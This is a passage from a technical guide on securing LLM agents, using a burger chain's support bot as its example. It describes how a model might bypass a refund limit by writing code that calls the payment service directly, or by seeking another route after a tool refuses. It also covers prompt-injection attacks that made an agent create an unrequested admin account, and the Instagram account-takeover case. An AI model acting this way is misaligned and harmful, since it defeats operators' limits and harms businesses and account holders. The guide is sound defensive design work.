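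By 2026 the method had become a standard product feature. In a later post also called *Code Mode*, Carey described how Cloudflare made more than 2,500 operations available through two tools. Their definitions take up about 1,000 tokens, while defining every operation as a separate tool would have taken 1.17 million. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes the feature as on by default in the company's portals, which give agents access to several sets of tools through one address. OpenAI also has a version in which the model writes JavaScript.

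### Tests with newer models

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared code with separate tool calls on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing and inventory. Rai, an independent researcher, settled the method of analysis before running the final test. The last column of the table shows how much code reduced token use when the model had a description of the data each tool returns.

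| Model | Separate calls | Code, returned data described | Code, no description | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

Without the descriptions, two of the three models did worse with code than with separate calls, because they had to write code to handle results they hadn't seen yet. With separate calls, a model sees each result before deciding what to do with it. Gemma's gain of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so they are weaker evidence than 119 independent tasks would be.

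Newer models also seem better suited to the method. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests and found that code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 19.7 to 26.9 percentage points lower with code, mainly because incorrectly formatted line breaks stopped their scripts from running.

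In that study, code had its largest advantage, 18.8 points, on tasks that needed a chain of at least 12 calls. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to make many calls at once, it began to leave some out at about 70 in JSON, but made all 100 with code. But the functions in this test only recorded the arguments they received, so it measured whether a model could write the right calls, not whether it could handle what real tools return.

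Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* that code used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than separate tool calls, with results of similar quality on most tasks. Some programs for tasks involving three sets of tools failed because the model left out a condition. Separate calls worked better when each result affected what to do next, as in an open-ended search, because the model could adjust after each call.

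### What a sandbox restricts

A program can do anything its environment allows, so a code agent needs a sandbox. The one described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* is a useful example because its limits are public:

- **Files:** a program can use only its own workspace directory, and it can't reach the host computer or other customers' sandboxes.
- **Network:** programs have no internet access, so they can't download software or send data to an outside server.
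- **Time:** when programs call tools, each block of code can run for up to 90 seconds.
- **Memory and disk:** each sandbox has 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of storage and one processor.

A sandbox protects credentials only if they are kept outside it. In Varda and Pai's design, the software that supervises the agent holds the API keys and adds them to approved calls outside the sandbox, so the agent's code never receives the keys and can't leak them.

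Developers can choose among three main kinds of sandbox.

A restricted interpreter runs a programming language without the functions a program would need to open files, use the network or start other programs. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes one based on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Cloudflare also uses V8. These environments start in milliseconds, and VentureBeat's *Cloudflare's new Dynamic Workers ditch containers to run AI agent code* reports Cloudflare's estimate that they start roughly 100 times faster than containers. Their main drawback is limited language support. PandasAI's home-made sandbox, by contrast, had to restrict ordinary Python.

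A container can run almost any program, including ordinary Python, and gives it a separate set of files and processes. But the container normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine. A flaw in the kernel can therefore allow a program to escape its container.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To reach the host, a program has to break through the software that simulates the hardware, which usually has fewer ways in than a shared kernel. Virtual machines generally need more memory and take longer to start, though lightweight versions have reduced the difference. For unknown code from the public, a virtual machine is usually the safest of the three.

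Researchers have found ways to escape all three kinds of sandbox, so operators have to keep their sandboxes updated and shouldn't store anything valuable where an escaped program could reach it. Some developers have no real sandbox. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* notes that the simplest way for developers to build the feature themselves is to run the model's code directly in their own application, which means running untrusted code outside a sandbox.

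Even a perfect sandbox doesn't restrict what a program does with the tools it is allowed to call. Felendler and colleagues demonstrated four attacks in which an attacker controlled text that an agent read from a tool server. In one, the agent created an administrator account that nobody had asked for, using only its available tools and without leaving its sandbox. Two of the attacks worked only on the agent that wrote code.

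The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so newer models might resist these particular attacks. The researchers also blocked all four with extra checks, including a second model that examined tool descriptions and results, but they didn't test those checks against attackers who knew about them.

### A refund limit that code can avoid

Suppose the chain lets its bot issue refunds of up to 50 dollars. A developer writes a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount. If the amount is more than 50 dollars, the tool refuses. Otherwise it sends the request to the payment service along with the chain's API key. The payment service itself will refund any amount up to the full price of the order.

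A customer who spent 500 dollars on catering demands a full refund. If the bot can reach the payment service only through the refund tool, the customer may get the model to request 500 dollars, but the tool will reject the request.

The chain later adds a Python interpreter so that the bot can do sums. The interpreter runs on the same server as the refund tool, where programs can read the payment key and contact the payment service. The model can now write a program that requests the 500 dollars directly, and the service pays because the key is valid. The refund tool's check still works, but this request bypasses the tool.

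All three conditions for a breach hold here. The customer can steer the model, the interpreter is a sink, and the payment key gives the program authority that the customer lacks. A breach might not require an attacker, since a model trying to complete the refund could look for another route after the tool rejects the request. A system prompt rule against this would be weak protection, given how often models made forbidden tool calls in McCauley and colleagues' tests.

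Isolating the interpreter more strongly from the rest of the server wouldn't help if the developer left the key and the connection inside it, because the program could use both without escaping.

Moving the key out of the sandbox is necessary but may not be enough. Cloudflare's *Building the agentic cloud* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that handles a sandbox's outgoing requests and can add credentials to them. If the chain's proxy added the payment key to every request bound for the payment service, the model's program could still obtain the 500 dollars without access to the key. The proxy would also have to restrict which requests it passes on. Cloudflare's proxy supports such rules, but developers have to write them.

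Letting code reach the payment service only through the refund tool is more reliable. OpenAI's runtime works this way by default. A program can affect the outside world only through the tools the developer has enabled for it, and the developer's application still carries out each call to its functions. A program's request for a 500-dollar refund is therefore refused just as a direct request would be.

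A developer can undo this protection by approving the wrong tool. OpenAI also lets programs call a shell, which runs commands and can start almost any other program on the computer. If that shell ran on a server that held the payment key, the model could again avoid the refund limit. Restricting programs to approved tools is therefore meaningful only if every approved tool is narrow.

A narrow tool can also have a badly designed limit. If the refund tool checks each call separately, a program can request 50 dollars ten times in a loop. A model could do the same with ten ordinary tool calls, but a loop makes it easier and can finish before anyone reviews the first refund, so the limit should apply to the whole order. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something. It also recommends approval before any high-impact action, whether or not a program requests the action.

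The chain could also have the payment service enforce the limit. On Cloudflare's server, as Carey describes it, a program can try any of more than 2,500 operations, but its access token carries only the permissions the user approved. Code can safely have broad access to a service if the service itself blocks whatever the user isn't allowed to do.

### What approved tools cost in performance

Restricting code to approved tools can make an agent less capable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared separate tool calls, programs limited to a fixed set of tools, and a general shell. On its first benchmark, 174 tasks in a simulated software company, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with separate calls, 52.9% with restricted programs and 69.4% with the shell. GPT-5.5 scored 45.3%, 45.1% and 67.1% respectively.

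The shell's lead was smaller on 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Opus 4.8 scored 41.1% with separate calls, 40.1% with restricted programs and 48.5% with the shell. Restricted programs still saved money in every comparison. On the software company tasks, they reduced Opus 4.8's average cost per task from $1.20 to $0.64, and the shell reduced it to $0.37.

Most of the improvement in quality thus came from general access rather than from writing code, which makes it harder to get the benefits of a code agent without its risks. But the researchers wrote the software company's 60 tools themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. Much of the work also involved coding or moving between applications, where a shell's flexibility is especially useful, while a bot that looks up orders has little need for it.

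Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a company can isolate it, and restricted programs where policy requires a fixed set of tools. For the refund bot, the chain would have to isolate the shell from the payment key and the connection to the payment service, as well as from the server's files. Without the key and the connection, the shell would be much safer, but it couldn't issue refunds.

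### Whether a shop bot needs an interpreter

The best argument for giving the burger bot an interpreter is that developers can't predict every question and write a tool for each. One customer might want the cheapest branch, and another might want nut-free food for 30 people for under 200 dollars. A model with an interpreter and access to the menus could answer both. Its arithmetic would be exact, and the chain could rent a ready-made sandbox instead of building one.

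The first argument against letting a support bot act through code is that most customers want to place an order, find a branch or ask about a refund, which takes one or two tool calls with short results. Anthropic tested programmatic tool calling on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Scores didn't change, and costs rose by roughly 8%. This is the most relevant measurement for a support bot, and it is more believable because Anthropic was reporting a poor result for its own product.

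Anthropic's results were much better for an agent with 75 project management tools, where programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38% without affecting accuracy. The burger bot has only a few tools. A program would also have to start and run before the bot could answer, so the customer might wait longer for a simple reply.

Even the price comparison doesn't require model-written code. If many customers ask for the cheapest branch, a developer can write those five lines of Python once and offer them as a tool that takes the name of a menu item. The bot would still need only two model calls and would read the same short result. The developer could also test the program in advance and handle the branch that calls its burger a "double cheese".

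An interpreter is therefore hard to justify for an ordinary ordering or support bot. It is easier to justify for an assistant that helps the chain's own analysts study thousands of orders, because their questions vary more and the results are much larger. If the chain still wants its public bot to answer unusual questions about menus, it can use a restricted interpreter whose only tools read public menus and prices. A customer who took full control of that interpreter could look up information already on the chain's website, such as the price of a cheeseburger in 20 branches.

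## Designing tools that limit what the model can do

A refund tool, unlike the menu interpreter, has to move money, so its safety depends on how much the developer lets it do and on what checks each request. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires.

### Narrow and broad tools

A narrow tool has three properties:

- It performs one business action, such as refunding an item.
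- Its arguments have fixed types and small ranges. The reason for a refund, for example, is one of four listed values instead of a sentence.
- The server decides whether to allow the action. It relies on the customer's login and the company's own records, never on what the model says about the customer.

A broad tool leaves the choice of action to the model. A tool that runs database queries can run any query the database account permits, and a tool that fetches any address can fetch any address the server can reach. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a mock concert website with only one tool, but because it could fetch any address, some models used it to delete user records.

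A developer can list everything a model could do with a narrow tool and decide whether the worst case is acceptable, but the list for a broad tool is usually too long to complete.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes three ways an application can give a model too much power. A tool may do more than the job requires, as when an assistant meant only to summarise emails can also send them. A tool may connect to other systems with too many permissions, such as a product search whose database account can delete records. Or the system may carry out high-impact actions without anyone's approval. The entry applies whether the model's bad output comes from an attack or a mistake.

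OWASP recommends that the systems behind the tools check whether each request is allowed, instead of relying on the model to decide. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, called it the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly.

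Tools that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a file assistant that can only search for files and move them, but could still put a sensitive file on a public network drive. Likewise, a burger chain's bot that can read order histories and email text to any address can leak them, so the chain has to review the bot's tools as a set.

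### Rebuilding the refund tool

The refund tool from the earlier example takes an order number and an amount, and its only check is a 50-dollar limit on each call. Five changes make it much harder to misuse:

1. **Derive the customer from the session.** The server knows who has logged in, so the tool needs no argument for the customer's identity. Someone may persuade the model that they are another customer or the chain's manager, but the model has no way to pass that claim to the tool.
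2. **Accept only that customer's order numbers.** The server searches the customer's own orders. If the number isn't among them, the tool replies "order not found", even if another customer has an order with that number. Nobody can then use the replies to learn which numbers exist.
3. **Cap the amount in the payment service.** The model names an item instead of an amount, and the server looks up what the customer paid for it. The payment service adds up the refunds on each order and refuses any that would take the total above 50 dollars. This stops a loop of small refunds, and it still works if a program bypasses the tool.
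4. **Require confirmation.** The application shows the item and amount from its own records, next to a button that the customer has to press. The model shouldn't write this text, since it might describe the refund wrongly.
5. **Record the decision.** The server stores the customer, order, amount, reason and result.

In simplified form, the tool now looks like this:

```python
def refund_item(session, order_number, item_number, reason):
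    order = find_order(order_number, owner=session.customer)
    if order is None:
        return "Order not found"
    amount = order.price_paid(item_number)
    if not customer_confirms(session, order, item_number, amount):
        return "Cancelled"
    result = payment_service.refund(order, amount)
    record(session.customer, order, amount, reason, result)
    return result
```

The model supplies the last three arguments, and the chain's software supplies `session`. A full version would also check that the item belongs to the order, and would record refusals and cancellations.

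The customer with the 500-dollar catering order can now get at most 50 dollars from the bot, however persuasive they are, but a customer with a genuine 80-dollar claim has to wait for a member of staff.

The confirmation button protects customers from the bot's mistakes and from instructions that someone else planted, but it doesn't protect the chain from a dishonest customer, who will simply press it. Staff approval might stop that customer, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so the chain should save staff approval for large or unusual claims.

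None of these changes can detect a false claim that a burger never arrived, so a customer with ten eligible orders could collect up to 500 dollars by lying. A human agent would face the same problem, and the chain can use the same remedies, such as a monthly limit for each customer.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the wider launch of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. The assistant could reset passwords and take other actions for users, initially on Facebook. Meta had also begun offering it to some people who couldn't log in to their accounts.

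That spring, outsiders used an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The model didn't need to write any code. An attacker asked to recover an account and gave an email address, and the system sent a password reset link there without properly checking that the address belonged to the account. The attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

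Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta counted 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* describes this as an upper limit because some of the suspicious logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the takeover spread on Telegram, and that intruders then briefly defaced accounts, including the Obama White House account, with pro-Iranian images.

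Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also required potentially affected users to prove their identity before using their accounts. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems.

According to the letter, a bug in "a separate code path" caused the failure, and the support tool itself "functioned as intended". Schneier (2026) instead argues in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that language model chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application", and that blocking one tactic will leave many others that nobody can block as a class.

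Meta has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI products, but its explanation fits the reported sequence of events. If the system would send a link to any address, nobody needed to trick the model. A server that sends links only to an address already on the account would stop this attack, whatever anyone told the bot. Schneier's argument is stronger for people who have also lost access to their email and phone. Somebody then has to judge their identity from other evidence, and a persuasive impostor might mislead a chatbot given that job.

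Either way, the approved action was too powerful for the checks around it. The refund tool can identify the customer by their login, but a recovery tool can't, because the person asking is locked out. It needs another proof of identity, such as access to the email address on file. Without that proof, Meta's tool let whoever asked use its access to other people's accounts.

This case shows that a company could close every route from the model to an interpreter and still have a serious breach. It isn't a counterexample to the three conditions for a breach through code, because no generated code was involved. If the burger chain let its bot change the email address on a customer's account, an attacker could take over the account and might see the customer's order history and any saved payment cards. The chain should leave that tool out or require confirmation through the old address.

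### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They propose six patterns for doing this, each of which makes the system somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The bot can't handle requests nobody listed or reason about what it finds |
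| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data | The bot can't change the plan after an unexpected result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to divide into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The planning model has to work with text it can't see |
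| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before seeing the data, and the program calls the tools | The program has to allow for every case in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes the final reply | The reply can't reflect details that an earlier step left out |

One of their ten case studies is a furniture shop's customer service bot that answers questions and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. The researchers assume that its reference material contains no product reviews, so injections would mainly come from the customer's own messages, either because the customer is dishonest or because an attacker has tricked an honest customer into pasting harmful text.

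To stop one customer from returning another's furniture, they recommend requiring a login or restricting the bot to the current customer's data. They call keeping the bot on topic the largest problem, and cite the Chevrolet dealership's bot as an example of the embarrassment an off-topic bot can cause. That ranking makes sense only if the identity checks work, and the Instagram takeovers a year later suggest that companies shouldn't assume they do.

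The action-selector design for this shop compares each message with a list of requests that an honest customer might make. If the message is similar enough to one of them, the software runs that request and sends back the result. Someone might still manipulate the comparison, but every request on the list should be safe to run. But the bot also blocks reasonable requests its developers didn't expect. It would suit "Where is my refund?" much better than an order for two cheeseburgers, one without pickles, and a salad if it costs less than the fries.

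To explain context minimisation, the researchers describe a customer who asks for a quote on a new car and tries to manipulate the model into giving a large discount. The model turns the message into a database search, and the software then deletes the message from the model's context. The model writes its reply from what remains, so the customer's arguments for a discount can't influence the reply. But the model also can't follow a reasonable request to keep the explanation simple unless the search preserves that request.

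The researchers support these designs with reasoning but don't measure how well they work in practice. They recommend combining the patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat. Plan-then-execute, for example, prevents a malicious calendar entry from adding an email to the plan, but not from changing the text of an email already in the plan.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

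CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, falls between a fixed list of actions and an agent that decides each step as it goes. The model can write a new plan for each request, but a separate interpreter controls what the plan may do with external data.

Suppose a customer asks the burger bot to send the receipt for their last order to the email address in the delivery note. The planning model might write this:

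```python
order = get_last_order()
address = ask_second_model("Find the email address", order.delivery_note)
send_receipt(order, to=address)
```

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on the dual LLM pattern he proposed in 2023. Applied to the receipt, it works like this:

1. The planning model sees the customer's request and the tool descriptions, but not the delivery note. It writes the plan in a restricted version of Python.
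2. The interpreter runs the plan and gives the note to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an email address.
3. The interpreter keeps a label on each value that shows where it came from. A courier may have written the note, so the note is untrusted, and `address` inherits that label.
4. Before sending the receipt, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted addresses. It then refuses or asks the customer to approve the address.

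An instruction hidden in the note can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads the note. But it could make the second model return the attacker's address. A system using only the dual LLM pattern would then send the receipt to that address, while CaMeL's label and policy would stop the receipt from being sent there.

The main test of CaMeL uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four settings, including banking and travel. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later tests found larger losses than this modest drop of seven percentage points.

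Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. Without its policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. The policies made some tasks impossible because they blocked actions that depended on untrusted data, even when the customer had asked for those actions.

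Across both models, five of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. In this test, most of the protection therefore came from fixing the plan before reading any outside data. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also prevented nearly half the useful work. They might matter more against attackers who design their text around CaMeL's plans. With only 16 tasks, the estimates of usefulness are quite imprecise.

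Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The tracking can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step, and it doesn't cover what passes through the loop that retries failed plans. CaMeL's design may be sound, but there is no formal proof that its interpreter enforces the policies correctly.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that one agent may put untrusted text into its request to another, which then treats the text as a trusted instruction. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. These tests used no data policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents'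 plans.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance, much less than in AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for screens it couldn't see. An attacker couldn't add new steps to the plan, but could use a fake button to steer the agent down the wrong branch of it.

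### Whether the policies are worth writing

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, which its developers acknowledge is a burden. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect this work to become unmanageable in companies with hundreds of tools, where different teams write overlapping rules. They propose keeping the policies in one place and building them from shared modules. Writing the policies for a burger bot with four tools would be a small job.

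*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens but has no explicit way to state rules about a whole run. For example, the chain might want a rule that every approved refund eventually reaches the customer, which is hard to express by checking one call at a time. Some rules of this kind belong elsewhere anyway. The payment service, for instance, enforces the limit on total refunds across all conversations.

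The loss of usefulness is the more serious objection, but its size depends on the policy. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent, another system that checks tool calls against policies, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies under the same enforcement system. It found that 33.2% of tasks still worked under a strict rule against consequential actions after reading untrusted content, compared with 62.5% under a rule based on where each piece of data came from.

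Garby and colleagues reply to this objection with "endorsement", in which the plan explicitly marks untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. The model has to do this before reading the data, so an attacker can't use the data to trigger an endorsement. Their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the data can't prevent this kind of attack if the user has chosen to trust the file.

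Better models also lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing the data. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those two also resisted almost all the AgentDojo attacks without CaMeL, which makes its protection look less necessary, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated in other tests.

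A bigger limitation for a shop bot is that CaMeL trusts the user's request. It can protect a customer from text that a stranger wrote, but it can't protect the burger chain from a customer who wants somebody else's refund, so the chain would still need the server-side checks in its refund tool. Tallam and Miller suggest screening users' messages for suspicious phrases, but this again relies on recognising attacks, and a customer can ask for an undeserved refund in ordinary words. They also note that the second model adds delay, which matters in a live chat.

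CaMeL makes more sense for a system like the bank assistant that Positive Security tested, which read payment references and invoices from strangers and could act on a customer's account. The burger bot reads almost nothing that a stranger wrote. The main exception is the free-text comment in its refund records, which the chain can keep from the bot by making the tool return only "pending", "approved", "refused" or "paid".

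## What structured output guarantees and what it leaves open

The rebuilt refund tool accepts a reason only if it is one of four listed values. A developer can restrict everything the model writes in the same way, by requiring it to fit a schema. Output of this kind is known as structured output. For the burger bot, a schema for one line of an order might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
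  "properties": {
    "action": {"enum": ["add", "remove", "other"]},
    "item": {"enum": ["Cheeseburger", "Double cheeseburger", "Fries", "Water"]},
    "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20}
  },
  "required": ["action", "item", "quantity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each `enum` lists the only values allowed in its field. Three actions, four items and 20 quantities make 240 possible outputs, none of which is a Python script. A full menu would raise the number to several thousand but still wouldn't allow a script. These limits hold only if something enforces the schema.

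### Asking, checking and constraining

The weakest method is to put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. The model may not comply, as with any other rule in a system prompt. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that, with some prompts, as many as half of the JSON objects from Google's Gemini were invalid.

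The application can also check the output after the model writes it, and reject or retry anything that doesn't fit the required format. Ordinary software does the checking, so this reliably keeps a script out of the order system. Like a topic classifier that checks replies, it adds cost and delay.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model writes by ruling out every next token that would break it. After GDELT switched to Gemini's constrained decoding, the JSON became "nearly flawless".

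The names of these features can be misleading. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that the company's older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, while the Structured Outputs feature also makes the output match the developer's schema. An object with one field containing a Python script is valid JSON, so JSON mode wouldn't restrict the burger bot to orders.

### How constrained decoding works

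Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens are allowed.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.

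If p(t) is the model's original probability for an allowed token t, the new probability is:

p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over allowed tokens u)

Suppose a customer asks for a Python script, and the bot must now fill in the action. For simplicity, only three tokens have any probability. The token "import", a common first word in Python programs, has probability 0.60, "other" has 0.25 and "add" has 0.15. The grammar doesn't allow "import", and the probabilities of the two allowed tokens add up to 0.40.

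| Token | Original probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| import | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| other | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| add | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

The customer can't get around this restriction, because the software applies the grammar whatever the message contains. However, the model must still choose one of the options the schema allows. If the developer had left "other" out of the schema, the probability of "add" would have risen to 100%, and the bot would have added a burger to the order when a customer asked for a script.

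OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. In the burger schema, the model can return "other" for unrelated input, and the application ignores the item and quantity that come with it.

### The free-text field

The schema leaves no room for conversation, so if a customer asks whether the fries contain gluten, the bot can only answer "other". The developer might add a fourth field, `"reply": {"type": "string"}`, for a message to the customer. A string can hold any text, so the bot can write Python again. The other three fields are as restricted as before, so the new field doesn't let the model change the basket in any new way.

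A developer can also leave room for free text by accident. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes one feature that constrains the model's reply and a separate one, strict tool use, that constrains its tool calls. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, written when OpenAI launched its version in 2024, quotes an explanation that function calling could return a text reply alongside the call, while the schema option returned only JSON. A bot with strict tools and an unconstrained reply can therefore still write a script in the chat.

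The most restrictive way to handle the reply is a template. The model fills in the action, item and quantity, and the chain's software writes "Added 2 cheeseburgers. Your total is $11.80." As with the refund confirmation, the model writes none of the message, so no script can appear in it, but a template also can't answer a question that nobody expected.

A length limit caps the cost of a reply, but a script that sorts a list of names can fit on one line. The limit is also hard to put in the schema. Anthropic doesn't support maximum string lengths, and OpenAI doesn't list them among its supported string rules. The developer could cap the model's total output instead, but this may cut off the JSON halfway and make the whole order unreadable. It is safer for the application to shorten the reply after reading the object.

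Both companies support patterns, which can restrict the characters in a string. A pattern that allowed only letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks would exclude the brackets that most programs need and the angle brackets that HTML tags need. The model could still explain in words how to write a program.

Whichever other methods it uses, the chain needs to display replies as plain text so that they don't run in a browser. This doesn't prevent a script from appearing in a reply.

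The last option is to have the first model return only the order and a second model, with no tools, write the reply. If the second model reads the customer's message, it may still write Python, but it can't change the basket. If it receives only the menu and the result of the order, this option has the same strengths and weaknesses as context minimisation. Either way, the chain pays for a second model call.

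For the burger bot, the best combination is probably templates for anything that changes the basket or states a price, and short plain-text replies for questions about the food. The bot would still occasionally write a script in those plain-text replies, where it does little harm.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI says its models will always follow the supplied schema, while Anthropic guarantees compliance "in most cases". Google's *Structured outputs* says developers can configure Gemini to generate responses that adhere to a supplied schema. Several exceptions and limits would affect the burger bot:

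- **Refusals.** If a model declines a request for safety reasons, its answer may not fit the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic returns it with the status code for a successful request, so the application has to check why the model stopped before reading the answer as an order.
- **Truncation.** With both companies, a response that reaches its token limit may be incomplete.
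- **Capital letters.** A Claude model may return "Double Cheeseburger" when the schema lists "Double cheeseburger", and the API reports no error. The menu lookup should therefore ignore capitalisation.
- **Number ranges.** OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values, except on fine-tuned models. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for them too. Anthropic doesn't support them, but it does allow a list of numbers, so a developer can list every quantity from 1 to 20.

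OpenAI and Anthropic both return an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature. This is much safer than ignoring the feature, because the developer finds out about the problem before any customer does.

Google also has a stricter mode, in which the entire output is one value from a list. *Output terstruktur*, the Indonesian edition of its guide, gives the example of choosing the family an instrument belongs to. The burger chain could use this mode to sort messages into "order", "refund" and "other", with no free text.

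### How often the schema holds

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained decoding systems on thousands of real schemas. It measured how many schemas each system accepted and how often the output complied with an accepted schema. The table shows some of the results, along with those for a model given only instructions and examples. The "large" schemas have 100 to 500 fields.

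| System | Function-call schemas accepted | Outputs that complied | Large schemas accepted | Outputs that complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | Under 1% | Not reported |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |

The two commercial systems rejected many schemas but nearly always enforced the ones they accepted. The open-source systems, Guidance and XGrammar, accepted more schemas but enforced them less reliably. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the open-source systems ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The figures are from January 2025, and providers have added features since. The results for function calls are the relevant ones for a burger order, because it has three fields.

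The researchers also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 feature categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. If a system accepts the burger schema but doesn't enforce the maximum quantity, the output can still contain an order for thousands of drinks. Operators of open-source systems should therefore also check the finished output, which adds almost no overhead.

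In current software, constrained decoding can slow generation modestly or speed it up. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.05 to 1.27 times with two models. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the Guidance library was more than twice as fast per token as the unconstrained model, because it can insert text that the schema already determines instead of generating it with the model.

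### A well-formed order can still be wrong

If a customer asks for a cheeseburger and the bot orders a double cheeseburger, the order still fits the schema, because the grammar has no information about what the customer wanted.

Verma tested how much a schema improves tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model chose the expected function and arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid JSON every time, but only about 55% of their calls were correct, and adding the schema didn't change that. For Qwen3 8B, the schema raised valid output from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Some of Qwen's calls had probably been right but badly formatted without the schema.

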